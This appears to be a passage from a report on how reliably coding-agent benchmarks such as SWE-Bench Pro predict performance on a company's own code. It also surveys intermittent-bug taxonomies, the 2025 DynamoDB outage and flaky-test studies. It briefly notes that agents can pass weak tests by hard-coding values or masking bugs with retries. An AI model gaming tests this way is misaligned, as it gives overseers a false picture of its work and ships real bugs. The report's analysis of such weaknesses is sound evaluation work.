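The fourth kind of fault in the SWE-Bench Pro audit is a test that checks too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Such tests raise the score, and they are the more dangerous fault for a company because the same patch would put a bug into production. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found this fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark, while the engineers chose it as the most common issue for 9.4 percent. The two reviews differed more on this category than on any other. Weak tests are hard to spot because nothing visibly fails, and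 a reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass. Terminal-Bench gives an example from CRUST-Bench, where an agent can pass a task by hard-coding a value.

Auditors can also count wrongly marked patches instead of faulty tasks. Morph cites a May 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve, in which the tests accepted incorrect patches 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time. Morph adds the two figures and concludes that the tests give the wrong result for about a third of all attempts. The wording suggests that the first figure is a share of incorrect patches and the second a share of correct ones. If so, adding them is a mistake, and the overall error rate is between 8.5 and 24 percent.

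On that reading, the effect on a score is easy to work out. If T is the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, the reported score S is

S = 0.76 × T + 0.085 × (1 − T)

| Tasks truly solved | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 35.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 76.0% |

The errors raise the scores of agents whose true success rate is below about 26 percent and lower the scores of agents above it. They also shrink differences, so two agents that are truly 40 points apart appear only 27 points apart. The formula assumes that error rates are the same for every agent. This cannot be quite right, because the formula allows a score of at most 76 percent, and OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3 percent on this benchmark. An agent that remembers or guesses what a strict test requires will avoid many wrong rejections.

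Benchmarks for speeding up code have a similar problem. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could remove specific bottlenecks from vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that run language models. It measured the speed of each patch and used a language model to judge whether the patch changed the relevant code. On SGLang, Claude Code's patches roughly matched or beat the human developers' patches for speed in 7 of 15 tasks, but only 4 of those 7 addressed the bottleneck described. The other three may still be useful because they make the program faster, but they are poor evidence that the agent can fix a bottleneck when someone points it out.

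A maintainer might also reject a patch that passes the tests, for instance because it duplicates existing code or makes a module harder to change. SWE-Bench Pro does not measure this. Deng and colleagues list code quality, security and maintainability among what future evaluations should assess.

### Familiar tasks in unfamiliar code

Chen and colleagues built a tool, SchrodingerRepo, to find out how much agents depend on recognising a well-known project. It makes four changes to a SWE-bench Verified task while keeping the program's behaviour, including the bug, the same:

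1. It rewords the issue. One language model paraphrases and reorders the text, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. It renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names containing "Query" can get "Ledger" too. The real files keep their names, and software translates between them and what the agent sees.
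3. It changes the order of functions and classes within a file, as far as the language allows.
4. It rewrites the code around the bug in a different form that does the same thing.

After the third and fourth changes, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that working features still worked and that the bug was still there. They applied both changes only to the files or passages that the reference patch affects, to limit the cost.

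| Model | Original tasks | All four changes | Drop in points | Drop from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | not reported |

The 14.4-point drop comes from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark. The other three models ran on all 500 tasks and lost 6.0 to 11.2 points. Renaming caused most of the decline. Rewording the issue didn't change the scores of two of the models and lowered the third's by 2 points.

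The agents also took more actions per task. GPT-5.4-mini went from about 11 to 20, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 46 to 100. Both spent more than 80 percent of the extra actions searching, reading and otherwise navigating the code. On the task django-11999, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch. A company may therefore pay more for work on its own code even where the success rate does not fall.

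These drops alone do not prove that the models had memorised anything, since a misleading name such as `LedgerSuite` for a set of database queries would slow down a human newcomer too. Chen and colleagues therefore made the same four changes to 110 tasks that appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release, whose fixes the model could not have seen in training. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the changes. If odd names made any task harder, this score should also have fallen, so the result suggests that the drop on the older tasks came from lost familiarity.

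However, the control is small and covers only one model. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks. A quarter of 19 successes is fewer than five tasks, and a difference that small could easily appear or disappear by chance among 110 tasks. The result supports familiarity as an explanation, but confusing names may still account for part of the drop.

Renaming also leaves Django's design unchanged. An agent that works out what `LedgerSuite` does can apply what it learned about `QuerySet` in training, whereas nothing in its training corresponds so closely to Heron. Scores could therefore fall more on real private code than these figures suggest.

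### The matched-control formula

To isolate the effect of exposure, an evaluator needs two sets of tasks that differ only in whether the model could have seen them:

exposure effect = score on public tasks − score on comparable unreleased tasks

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "comparable". The same model has to run in the same harness with the same limits on time and cost. The two sets must also be equally hard, with equally detailed descriptions and equally reliable tests. If any of these conditions fails, the subtraction gives a mixture:

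observed gap = exposure + difference in difficulty + difference in harness + difference in grading + chance

Suppose an agent solves 60 percent of a public set and 45 percent of the bank's own tasks. The bank then gives both sets to developers who know neither codebase, and they solve 80 and 72 percent within the same time limit. The developers' 8-point gap cannot come from a model's training data, so it roughly estimates how much of the agent's 15-point gap is due to difficulty. The remaining 7 points or so are due to exposure and the other causes. This split is approximate because harder tasks may not lower people's and agents' scores by the same number of points.

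This breakdown is useful to a company that has only public scores and wants to know how far to discount them. A company that has already tested an agent on a good sample of its own tasks does not need it, because those results directly measure the agent's performance on them.

### SWE-Bench Pro's public and private scores

SWE-Bench Pro is the best available source of paired scores. Deng and colleagues divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets:

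| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | tasks and scores published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | tasks kept private, no scores published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | tasks kept private, scores published |

The open-source projects in SWE-Bench Pro use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. The benchmark's designers expected this to deter AI companies from training on the code, but OpenAI still found some contamination. The cases were rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole patch word for word.

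The commercial set does not help with intermittent bugs, because its builders also required a fail-to-pass test and dropped any task whose results varied over repeated runs of the reference solution.

When the benchmark came out, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7 percent on the public set and 17.8 percent on the commercial set, while GPT-5 scored 23.1 and 14.9 percent. The paper by Deng and colleagues has six such pairs of scores and gives GPT-5's public score as 23.3 percent, at the medium reasoning setting. The last column below shows a 95 percent margin of error for each gap, calculated from the number of tasks in each set.

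| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | ±5.3 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 | ±5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | ±5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | ±4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | ±4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | ±2.7 |

Every model scored lower on private code. The gap is larger than chance would readily explain for both GPT-5 settings and Claude Sonnet 4, but falls just short of that threshold for Claude Opus 4.1. The true margins of error are somewhat wider than those calculated, because the calculation treats tasks as independent when tasks from the same project resemble each other.

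These pairs meet only some of the conditions for a matched comparison. The model and harness are the same. The public runs had a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, and the commercial runs appear to have had the same limits. Whether the two sets are equally difficult is unknown, because the published figures on patch size and task type describe the public set. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower commercial scores to the difficulty of navigating company codebases, which would exist even if no model had ever seen the public code. The quality of the grading on the commercial set is also unknown, because the July 2026 audit covered only the public set.

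The held-out set could settle part of this. Its tasks mirror the public ones and come from the same kind of project, but nobody outside Scale AI has seen them. The public score minus the held-out score would show how much of the public score comes from the release of the tasks, and the held-out score minus the commercial score would show the effect of moving from open-source to company code. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reserves the held-out set for internal use and future analysis, according to its *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard page.

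Newer models do much better on the commercial set, and most of them still show a clear gap. Morph copied Scale's commercial leaderboard on 14 September 2026. Four of its models ran in mini-swe-agent, the harness that Scale Labs also used for their public scores:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | ±6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (xHigh) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | ±7.0 |
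| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | ±7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | ±7.1 |

The doubts about difficulty and grading apply here too, and the leaked version histories raise another. The bug report about the leak concerned this same harness, and Scale has not published which build produced each score. If the commercial containers held no usable history, the leak would have raised only the public scores and widened the gap. If they did hold usable history, both sets of scores may be too high.

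Other pairs of scores on these leaderboards are not comparable. Morph sets Claude Sonnet 4's commercial score of 9.1 percent beside a public score of 42.7 percent, but the public score comes from a later run with 250 turns and no cost limit. Under the 50-turn limit, the same model scored 17.6 percent on the public set. The looser limits therefore account for about 25 of the 34 points between Morph's two figures, and private code and other differences between the sets account for the remaining 8.5 or so.

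Tight turn limits may also hurt an agent more in unfamiliar code. In the SchrodingerRepo experiment, DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged about 100 actions per task once the names had changed, and a limit of 50 turns would have cut off many of those attempts. So the 2025 gaps could be larger than a company would see if it let its agents run longer.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2

Morph reports that Scale released a second version of the public set, with 642 validated tasks, on 22 September 2026. The reference patches now pass on every task, the agent works offline, and grading happens in a fresh environment. V2 has 89 fewer tasks than the original, but the July audit had classed at least 200 as broken, so Scale must have repaired many of those tasks or disagreed with the audit.

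In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, at 99.4 percent, or about four failures in 642 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.2 percent in mini-swe-agent, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1 percent in Claude Code. On a subset of 51 especially hard tasks, Opus 5 failed one, for a score of 98.0 percent, and the other two models each scored about 92 percent.

This score is not directly comparable with the best commercial score of 51.5 percent, which is 48 points lower, because the two come from different models and different tasks. None of the V2 leaders appears on the commercial leaderboard that Morph copied, and the commercial tasks have not gone through a published audit. Newer models and repaired tests each account for some of the difference. Exposure to the tasks may also contribute, since most of the V2 tasks had presumably been public for a year. To measure the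 gap for Opus 5, Scale would have to run it in Claude Code on the 276 commercial tasks, after checking those tasks as carefully as the public ones.

The top V2 scores are also too high and too close together to show which of the three leaders would do best on a company's own code. They differ by 0.3 points, or about two tasks, which is within the margins of error that Scale Labs gives.

### Whether rankings carry over

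A company choosing between agents can tolerate inflated scores as long as the best agent on public code is also the best on its own code. SWE-Bench Pro provides some evidence that rankings carry over. Among the six model settings from 2025, 12 of the 15 possible pairs came out in the same order on the public and commercial sets. The three exceptions were close. On the commercial set, Claude Opus 4.1 overtook both GPT-5 settings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook Claude Sonnet 4 by one point. The public scores did separate strong models from weak ones, with GPT-4o far behind on both sets.

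Agreement is worse among strong models. Of the six pairs among the four newer models, only three keep the same order on both sets. GPT-5.4 was second on the public set and last on the commercial one. But the three models below Muse Spark 1.1 on the commercial set scored within 4 points of each other, and each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. With only 276 tasks, the commercial set is too small to establish their true order, so it can't confirm or refute the public ranking.

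Model rankings can change even between tasks in public code. *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a varied set of coding tasks based on Django. The order of models on one benchmark often did not hold on others. Models with extra training on records of agents solving SWE-bench tasks showed little or no gain on the new tasks. SWE-bench also includes Django, so changing the kind of task was enough to lose most of the benefit.

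*ISO-Bench* shows the sharpest reversal. Nangia and colleagues tested four agents on 39 tasks from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. They counted a patch as a success if it made the code about as fast as the human patch did and addressed the right bottleneck.

| Agent | Model | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE-Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 80.0% |
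| Codex CLI | GPT-5 | 20.5% | 80.0% |
| TRAE-Agent | GPT-5 | 17.9% | 86.7% |

Claude Code ranked first on one project and last on the other, SGLang, where it solved 4 of 15 tasks. The other three agents solved 12, 12 and 13. With so few tasks, the order of those three means nothing, but the gap between them and Claude Code is unlikely to be chance. Both projects are open source and do the same job, so neither secrecy nor an unfamiliar field can explain the reversal.

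The first two rows also use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It did better in Claude Code on vLLM and much better in TRAE-Agent on SGLang, so the better harness depended on the project. If the bank picks a model from a public leaderboard and then runs it in a different harness on its own code, the change of harness and the change of code can each reorder the results.

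## Which kinds of bug fail only sometimes

Since at least the 1980s, reliability engineers have sorted bugs by how regularly they cause failures. These categories help show which of a company's failures an ordinary fail-to-pass test can represent, and what a tester would have to control to reproduce the others.

### Bugs that disappear on a second try

In the 1980s, Tandem Computers sold machines to customers who could not tolerate downtime. Important programs ran as a pair of processes, and if the first one failed, the second took over. This obviously helps when hardware breaks. It also helps with software bugs, though the reason is less obvious because both processes run the same code.

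Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, conjectured that most faults in production software are "soft", meaning that the same operation usually works if the program resets and tries again. Reviews, testing and months of use have already removed most of the bugs that fail every time. The remaining bugs appear only under rare conditions, such as a device glitch, full storage or a missing lock at the wrong moment, and those conditions have usually changed by the second attempt. Gray called a bug that still fails on retry a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's solid model of the atom. He called the others Heisenbugs, after Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because trying to observe one can make it disappear.

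On this account, two processes running in lockstep give no protection, because they execute the same instructions under the same conditions and fail together. A backup that retries the operation a moment later has a good chance of succeeding.

Gray tested the idea on error logs from several dozen systems, all for the spooler, a program that queues print jobs. Retrying worked for 131 of 132 software faults. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single program and because an error log records occurrences, not distinct bugs. One Heisenbug that occurred fifty times could account for fifty of the 131. Gray also cited a study of IBM's MVS operating system, where recovery routines covered about 90 percent of software faults and succeeded in 76 percent of those cases, or roughly 68 percent of all faults.

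Retrying is a sensible way to keep a bank running, but it makes repairs harder to grade. An agent could stop most of these failures by wrapping the faulty operation in a retry, which masks the bug without fixing it.

### Mandelbugs and software aging

Bruce Lindsay coined the word "Heisenbug" to mean only faults that change their behaviour when someone probes them. Many researchers now use the broader term "Mandelbug", named after the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) describes Mandelbugs as faults that appear to behave chaotically.

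A bug can appear chaotic for two reasons. The visible failure may come long after the original error, so repeating the user's last few steps does not reproduce the failure. For example, the bank's software might store a wrong interest rate on Monday and produce a wrong statement on Friday. Or the failure may depend on something outside the program, such as the operating system's scheduling, other software or the hardware. *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance* (Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez, 2024) defines Mandelbugs by this dependence on the system environment. The difference matters for evaluation because a tester can reproduce the wrong statement every time by replaying the whole week, but replaying two deposits will not reliably reproduce a lost update.

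Some Mandelbugs, called aging-related bugs, become more likely to cause a failure the longer a system runs. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) gives the Patriot missile-defence system as a typical example. Its software counted time in tenths of a second and converted that count slightly imprecisely, so the error in each target's predicted position grew until a restart set the clock back to zero. In February 1991, a Patriot system in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, and 28 American soldiers died. A one-minute test after a restart would have shown almost no error, but a test that began with the clock several days ahead should have shown a large one on every run.

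*Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes testing as effective against Bohrbugs but considerably less suitable for Mandelbugs. The Patriot example suggests that its suitability for Mandelbugs depends on whether the tester knows which condition to change.

### What the fix changes and what sets off the failure

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes IBM researchers' scheme for recording this condition. The scheme gives each defect two separate labels, a type and a trigger.

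The type describes what the programmer changed to fix the defect. There are eight:

- function: a capability that needs a formal design change
- interface: communication with other components
- checking: validation of data before use
- assignment: a few lines, such as a wrong starting value
- timing/serialization: management of shared or real-time resources
- algorithm: a method that the programmer can replace without a design change
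- build/package/merge: mistakes in version control or in assembling the product
- documentation.

The trigger for an intermittent bug might be a heavy workload, recovery from an earlier failure or a new hardware platform. An engineer can often identify the trigger when a customer reports the problem, well before anyone has a fix.

You cannot tell from a defect's type how regularly it will fail. Suppose the bank's software rebuilds its ledger after a server restart, and one line sets a wrong opening balance. The type is assignment and the trigger is recovery, so every test that never restarts a server will pass, even though an assignment defect sounds harmless and repeatable. Conversely, a thread that waits for a lock it already holds has a timing defect, yet it hangs every time it reaches that line.

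The categories that benchmark builders use mostly describe the fix, so they can't show whether the tasks resemble the failures a company sees in production. Chillarege and colleagues note that triggers such as workload and recovery do not apply to unit tests, where the test case is the trigger. The same is true of most SWE-bench tasks, whose bugs surface because someone runs the right test.

Chillarege and colleagues recommend comparing the triggers of defects found in system testing with those of defects found by customers. A large difference suggests gaps in the testing. The bank could compare its own failures with a benchmark in the same way, by labelling its last 200 production failures and the benchmark's tasks by trigger. If 30 percent of the failures arose under heavy load and none of the tasks involved load, the benchmark score would provide no evidence about those failures.

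A company would have to count its own failures to learn what triggers them, since guesses can be badly wrong. Timing triggered 12.4 percent of the defects that corrupted main storage in IBM's MVS operating system, though many people at IBM had believed it was the main trigger. The dominant trigger was boundary conditions, such as values at the edge of the permitted range. Counts from one product may not apply to another. Over about three years of customer use, most triggers for IBM's DB2 database involved stress or workload, while those for IMS, an older IBM database, were spread much more evenly.

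### How common intermittent bugs are

Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi examined faults in the on-board software of 18 space missions run by NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* reports that of 520 software faults, apparently from this study, 61.4 percent were Bohrbugs and 36.5 percent were Mandelbugs, with 4.4 percent aging-related. The last figure must be a share of all 520 faults (23 of them), because no whole number out of the 190 Mandelbugs rounds to 4.4 percent.

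Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, estimated the share of Mandelbugs among the defects customers had found in one product by deciding which triggers indicate a Mandelbug and counting the defects. The estimates ranged from about 20 to 40 percent. The share seemed to fall as the product aged, but it should rise if Gray is right that use in production removes repeatable bugs first. Chillarege warned against generalising from this single case.

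*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 failures in five open-source distributed databases and data-processing systems, which run across several servers. The researchers sampled the failures at random from user reports dated 2010 or later that carried one of the three highest priority labels. They classed 51 of them (26 percent) as non-deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of inputs does not guarantee the failure.

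| Sample | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 132 logged faults in Tandem's spooler | retry succeeded | 99% |
| 520 faults, apparently in NASA mission software | Mandelbug | 36.5% |
| Customer-found defects in one product | trigger typical of a Mandelbug | about 20–40% |
| 198 severe failures in five open-source systems | same inputs do not guarantee failure | 26% |

The lower three rows are fairly close, but they measure somewhat different things. They also count distinct bugs rather than the individual failures a company experiences. Developers can usually fix a Bohrbug soon after the first report, but an intermittent bug may keep causing failures for years while they try to reproduce it. Intermittent bugs could therefore make up a much larger share of failures than of bugs, which may partly explain why Gray's figure is so high.

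Other studies look only at concurrency bugs, in which threads or processes interfere with each other, so they can't show what share of all bugs these make up. In the best known, *Learning from Mistakes* (2008), Lu, Park and colleagues searched the bug databases of MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice for words such as "race" and "deadlock". From thousands of matches they picked about 500 reports with clear explanations and fixes, then checked them manually and found 105 concurrency bugs.

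Of these, 31 were deadlocks, in which threads wait for each other forever. In 22 percent of the deadlocks, a single thread was waiting for something it already held. Of the other 74 bugs, 97 percent followed one of two patterns. In an atomicity violation, another thread interrupts steps that the programmer meant to happen as a unit, as with the two deposits. In an order violation, one step happens before another that should have come first. Many of the developers' first attempts at a fix were wrong. They fixed 73 percent of the 74 without adding or changing locks, so a grader that looked for a new lock in an agent's patch would reject many good repairs.

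Most of the bugs had surprisingly simple triggers. For 96 percent of the 105 bugs, running certain steps of just two threads in a particular order guaranteed the failure. For 92 percent, ordering at most four memory accesses was enough. The lost deposit also depends on the order of only four accesses, two reads and two writes.

Both the search and the selection probably make the sample easier than the full population. *Identifying Concurrency Bug Reports via Linguistic Patterns* (2026) notes that most such studies use keyword searches, which return many irrelevant reports and so require hours of manual checking. Searches can also miss relevant reports, such as one from a customer who writes "my balance is sometimes short" without using any of the keywords. Lu and colleagues add that users under-report concurrency bugs. By requiring a clear explanation, they also left out the bugs that nobody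 had managed to diagnose.

Recent counts do not give an updated overall share of bugs that fail intermittently. *SysPro* (2026) examined 1,210 reports of concurrency bugs between processes and describes a tool that reproduced 23 of 24 real bugs from their reports, though a person had to write the test case when the report did not include one. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) sorted 273 bugs in software for building AI agents by what triggered them. Configuration played a part in 251 of them (92 percent), but the categories do not separate repeatable from intermittent failures. Twelve bugs involved unusual output from a language model, such as malformed data that the software could not read. Users would see such a failure only occasionally, since the model's output varies, but a tester who had saved the bad output could reproduce it at will.

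### Failures that only look random

Yuan and colleagues found that 74 percent of the failures they studied were deterministic, even though the systems were well tested and many organisations used them every day. Ninety percent of the failures needed no more than three input events, such as writing a file or starting a service. The researchers also judged that a unit test could reproduce 77 percent, or 153 failures. They reproduced 73 failures by hand, so for at least 80 of the 153, they based that judgement on reading reports, code and patches.

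One of their examples comes from HDFS, a system that stores files in blocks and keeps copies on several servers:

1. A user uploads a file while only one server is available. HDFS gives the block the version number 100 and puts "version 100" on a list of blocks that need another copy.
2. The user adds to the file. The block becomes version 101, but the list still has version 100.
3. A second server joins. HDFS asks the first server to copy version 100, which no longer exists, and the first server refuses.

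The block never gets its second copy, and the data is lost if the first server breaks. These three events cause the failure every time they happen in this order, but it would look random to an administrator who sees one unprotected block among thousands.

A simple formula separates the two sources of rarity. Let c be the chance that an operation in ordinary use meets the conditions for a failure, and f the chance that it fails once those conditions hold. Then

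p = c × f

The conditions for the HDFS bug rarely arise, so c is small, but they always cause a failure, so f is 1. If the conditions arise once in a million operations, p is one in a million, but a test that creates them will fail on every run. The value of f depends on how much the tester controls. If the tester only starts two deposits at about the same time, f may be small, but if the tester also dictates the order of the reads and writes, f rises to 1.

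Even among the 51 non-deterministic failures, 27 depended only on when an outside event arrived relative to a step inside the system. In one HBase failure, a database server briefly lost its network connection, and the coordinating server assumed it had failed and began recovering its data from an old log. The first server then reconnected, opened a new log and accepted new data before its replacement took over. The recovery ignored the new log, so the new data was lost. The developers wrote a unit test that started three processes on one machine and called the steps in the order that caused the failure.

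Most of the other 24 failures came from threads interfering with each other. Yuan and colleagues reproduced ten of these, but had to insert pauses into the code to trigger the harder ones. Adding a single line of logging could make such a failure stop appearing, which is what Lindsay originally meant by a Heisenbug.

These results suggest that benchmarks could include many more production failures than they do. Of the failures, 37 percent were guaranteed to occur with one server, and 98 percent with three. A test can often imitate three servers by running three processes in one container.

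A failure that is easy to reproduce after diagnosis may still have been very hard to diagnose. The order of events mattered in 88 percent of the failures that needed more than one event. The logs recorded all the necessary events in 84 percent of cases, but even a minimal reproduction produced a median of 824 log messages. If a benchmark's issue text lists the three HDFS events, the task no longer tests whether an agent could have found them. The sample also favours solvable cases, because it includes only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved.

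Failures can also look random because two bugs produce similar symptoms. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers investigated crashes in Rockset, a database system the company runs. According to OpenAI, they saw crashes across several regions and types of hardware, wrongly ruled out a hardware fault, and looked for a single software cause. They found two separate problems once they had built a complete data set of the crashes (InfoQ, 2026). One was a short timing window in the code, which they closed by changing the order of two instructions. An agent given only one of those crash reports would have lacked the evidence needed to distinguish the two problems.

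### The race behind the AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a rare timing bug in Amazon's private code cut off access to DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events in detail.

Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan for spreading traffic across DynamoDB's machines. Programs called DNS Enactors then copy the plan into Amazon's DNS service, one name ("endpoint") at a time. Three Enactors work independently in separate locations, so updates continue if one breaks. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

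With two of the Enactors labelled A and B, the failure went as follows:

1. A checked its plan, found it newer, and started work. Unusually long delays forced it to retry several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. B took one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. B then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
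5. At the same time, A reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote B's new plan with its old one. A's check was long out of date and did not prevent this.
6. B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. Every address for the endpoint disappeared.
7. The missing plan left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply any further plan.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM. Knock-on failures in other services lasted until 2:20 PM.

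The trigger was an unusual delay in Enactor A, combined with B's clean-up starting at just the wrong time. AWS does not explain the delay. The bug is a Mandelbug, since the same plans and code cause no harm when the Enactors run at normal speed. Nothing in the report suggests that the risk grew with running time, so the bug was probably not aging-related. In the terms that Lu and colleagues use for threads, it resembles an atomicity violation, because A's check and its later write needed to happen as a unit. Its type in IBM's scheme depends on the repair. AWS has said only that it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans, but the most likely type is timing/serialization.

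The bug fits Gray's theory less well because the trigger passed quickly but the damage remained. Retrying could not help, and engineers had to repair the records by hand. Retries and redundancy also contributed to the failure. Enactor A kept retrying until it had applied its outdated plan, and the race required a second Enactor, which was there for resilience.

An ordinary test would probably start an Enactor, give it a plan and check the resulting DNS records. The faulty code passes that test, and would almost certainly pass one with two Enactors, A and B, running at normal speed. Only a developer who had already found the bug would know how to write a test that fails reliably. That test has to hold A back after its check, let the Planner produce enough plans for A's to count as very old, let B finish, and release A before the clean-up deletes A's plan. It also has to check that the endpoint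 still has addresses and that later plans still work.

After the outage, Amazon's engineers could write such a test, and the bug could become a repeatable benchmark task. The test would have to pause A between its check and the write that follows. If it paused A only at the start of its run, it would pass an incomplete fix in which an agent made each Enactor repeat its check just before every write. That fix would shorten the dangerous interval from A's whole run to the moment between check and write, but it wouldn't eliminate it. A complete fix has to make the check and the write a single operation and ensure that the clean-up never deletes an active plan.

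The outage also exposed two problems with different triggers. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, lost track of many of them while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that registrations timed out before they could finish, and the retries added more work. The trigger was the load during recovery, and AWS said it would build tests for that recovery process. The second problem was in Redshift, a data-analysis service. A defect made it depend on the Northern Virginia region to look up certain users, so customers in every region lost access with those accounts for about an hour and a half. The conditions that exposed this defect were rare, but a test that blocked the connection to Northern Virginia should have failed every time.

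### Classes of bug by trigger

In the table below, "every time" means an ordinary fail-to-pass test can represent the bug once someone has set up the right conditions. Tests for the other classes need many runs, heavy load, long operation or control over timing.

| Trigger | Example | How repeatable | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | Django accepts a username ending in a line break | every time | one run with that input |
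| Limit or boundary | storage fills up or a counter overflows | every time at the limit | a test that starts close to the limit |
| Rare sequence of events | HDFS never makes a second copy of a block | every time in that order | a unit test that replays the events |
| Configuration or a failed dependency | Redshift cannot look up users in another region | every time under that condition | the usual tests under other settings, or with the dependency blocked |
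| Outside event during an internal step | HBase loses new data during recovery | some runs, or every time with the step held back | a test that pauses the step and sends the event |
| Order of threads | the bank loses a deposit | very few runs, or every time in a forced order | forced thread order, or a great many runs |
| Delay between servers | DynamoDB's active DNS plan disappears | very few runs, or every time with the right delays | several processes, with one held back at chosen points |
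| Heavy load or recovery | EC2's server registrations keep expiring | increasingly likely as load rises | a load test that includes recovery from an outage |
| Long running time | Patriot's position error grows | increasingly likely until a restart | a long run, or a clock set ahead |

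## What flaky tests show about intermittent failures

Companies seldom have good records of production failures that depend on timing. A customer may report days later that a balance is too low, and the logs may not show which thread ran first. Companies have much better records of test results. A continuous integration (CI) system builds the software and runs its tests whenever developers change the code, and it stores each result with the version that produced it. Large projects collect millions of these results. If a test both passes and fails on the same version, the stored results show intermittent behaviour before anyone has diagnosed it.

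These records don't show whether the fault lies in the test, its environment or the product. If a test of the bank's transfers fails once and then passes, the test may have checked the balance too early, the test machine may have run short of memory, or two transfers may have interfered with each other.

### What makes tests flaky

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) give a widely used breakdown of causes in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*. They searched the commit messages of Apache Software Foundation projects for "intermit" or "flak" and found 486 likely fixes of distinct flaky tests across 51 projects. They studied 201 of these fixes closely and established the cause in 161.

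| Cause | Fixes | Share of 161 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous wait | 74 | 46% | the code uses a result from another thread or server before it is ready |
| Concurrency | 32 | 20% | threads interfere with each other in some other way |
| Test order | 19 | 12% | a test depends on what earlier tests left behind |
| Resource leak | 11 | 7% | code fails to release memory or connections |
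| Network | 10 | 6% | a connection is slow or fails |
| Time, files, randomness and others | 17 | 11% | various |

(The counts add up to 163, presumably because two fixes had two causes each.)

A test for the database HBase had a typical asynchronous wait. It started a server, paused for two seconds and checked that the server was online. When the server took longer to start, the test failed, even if nothing was wrong with HBase. The developers replaced the fixed pause with a call that waits until the server responds, and gave the whole test a 180-second limit.

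Other flaky tests failed because of a fault in the product. Of the fixes, 24 percent changed the product's own code, and 94 percent of those repaired a bug, so about 23 percent of the flaky tests had exposed a real fault. The true share could be higher, because Luo and colleagues set aside commits that concerned only the product. It could also be lower, because they studied only flaky tests that someone had fixed, and developers may work harder on a test once it points to a product bug.

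Of the 486 fixes, 188 had no bug report, so SWE-bench's search for linked issues would have missed them.

Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) studied flaky tests in private code at Microsoft and found that asynchronous waits were the most common cause there too.

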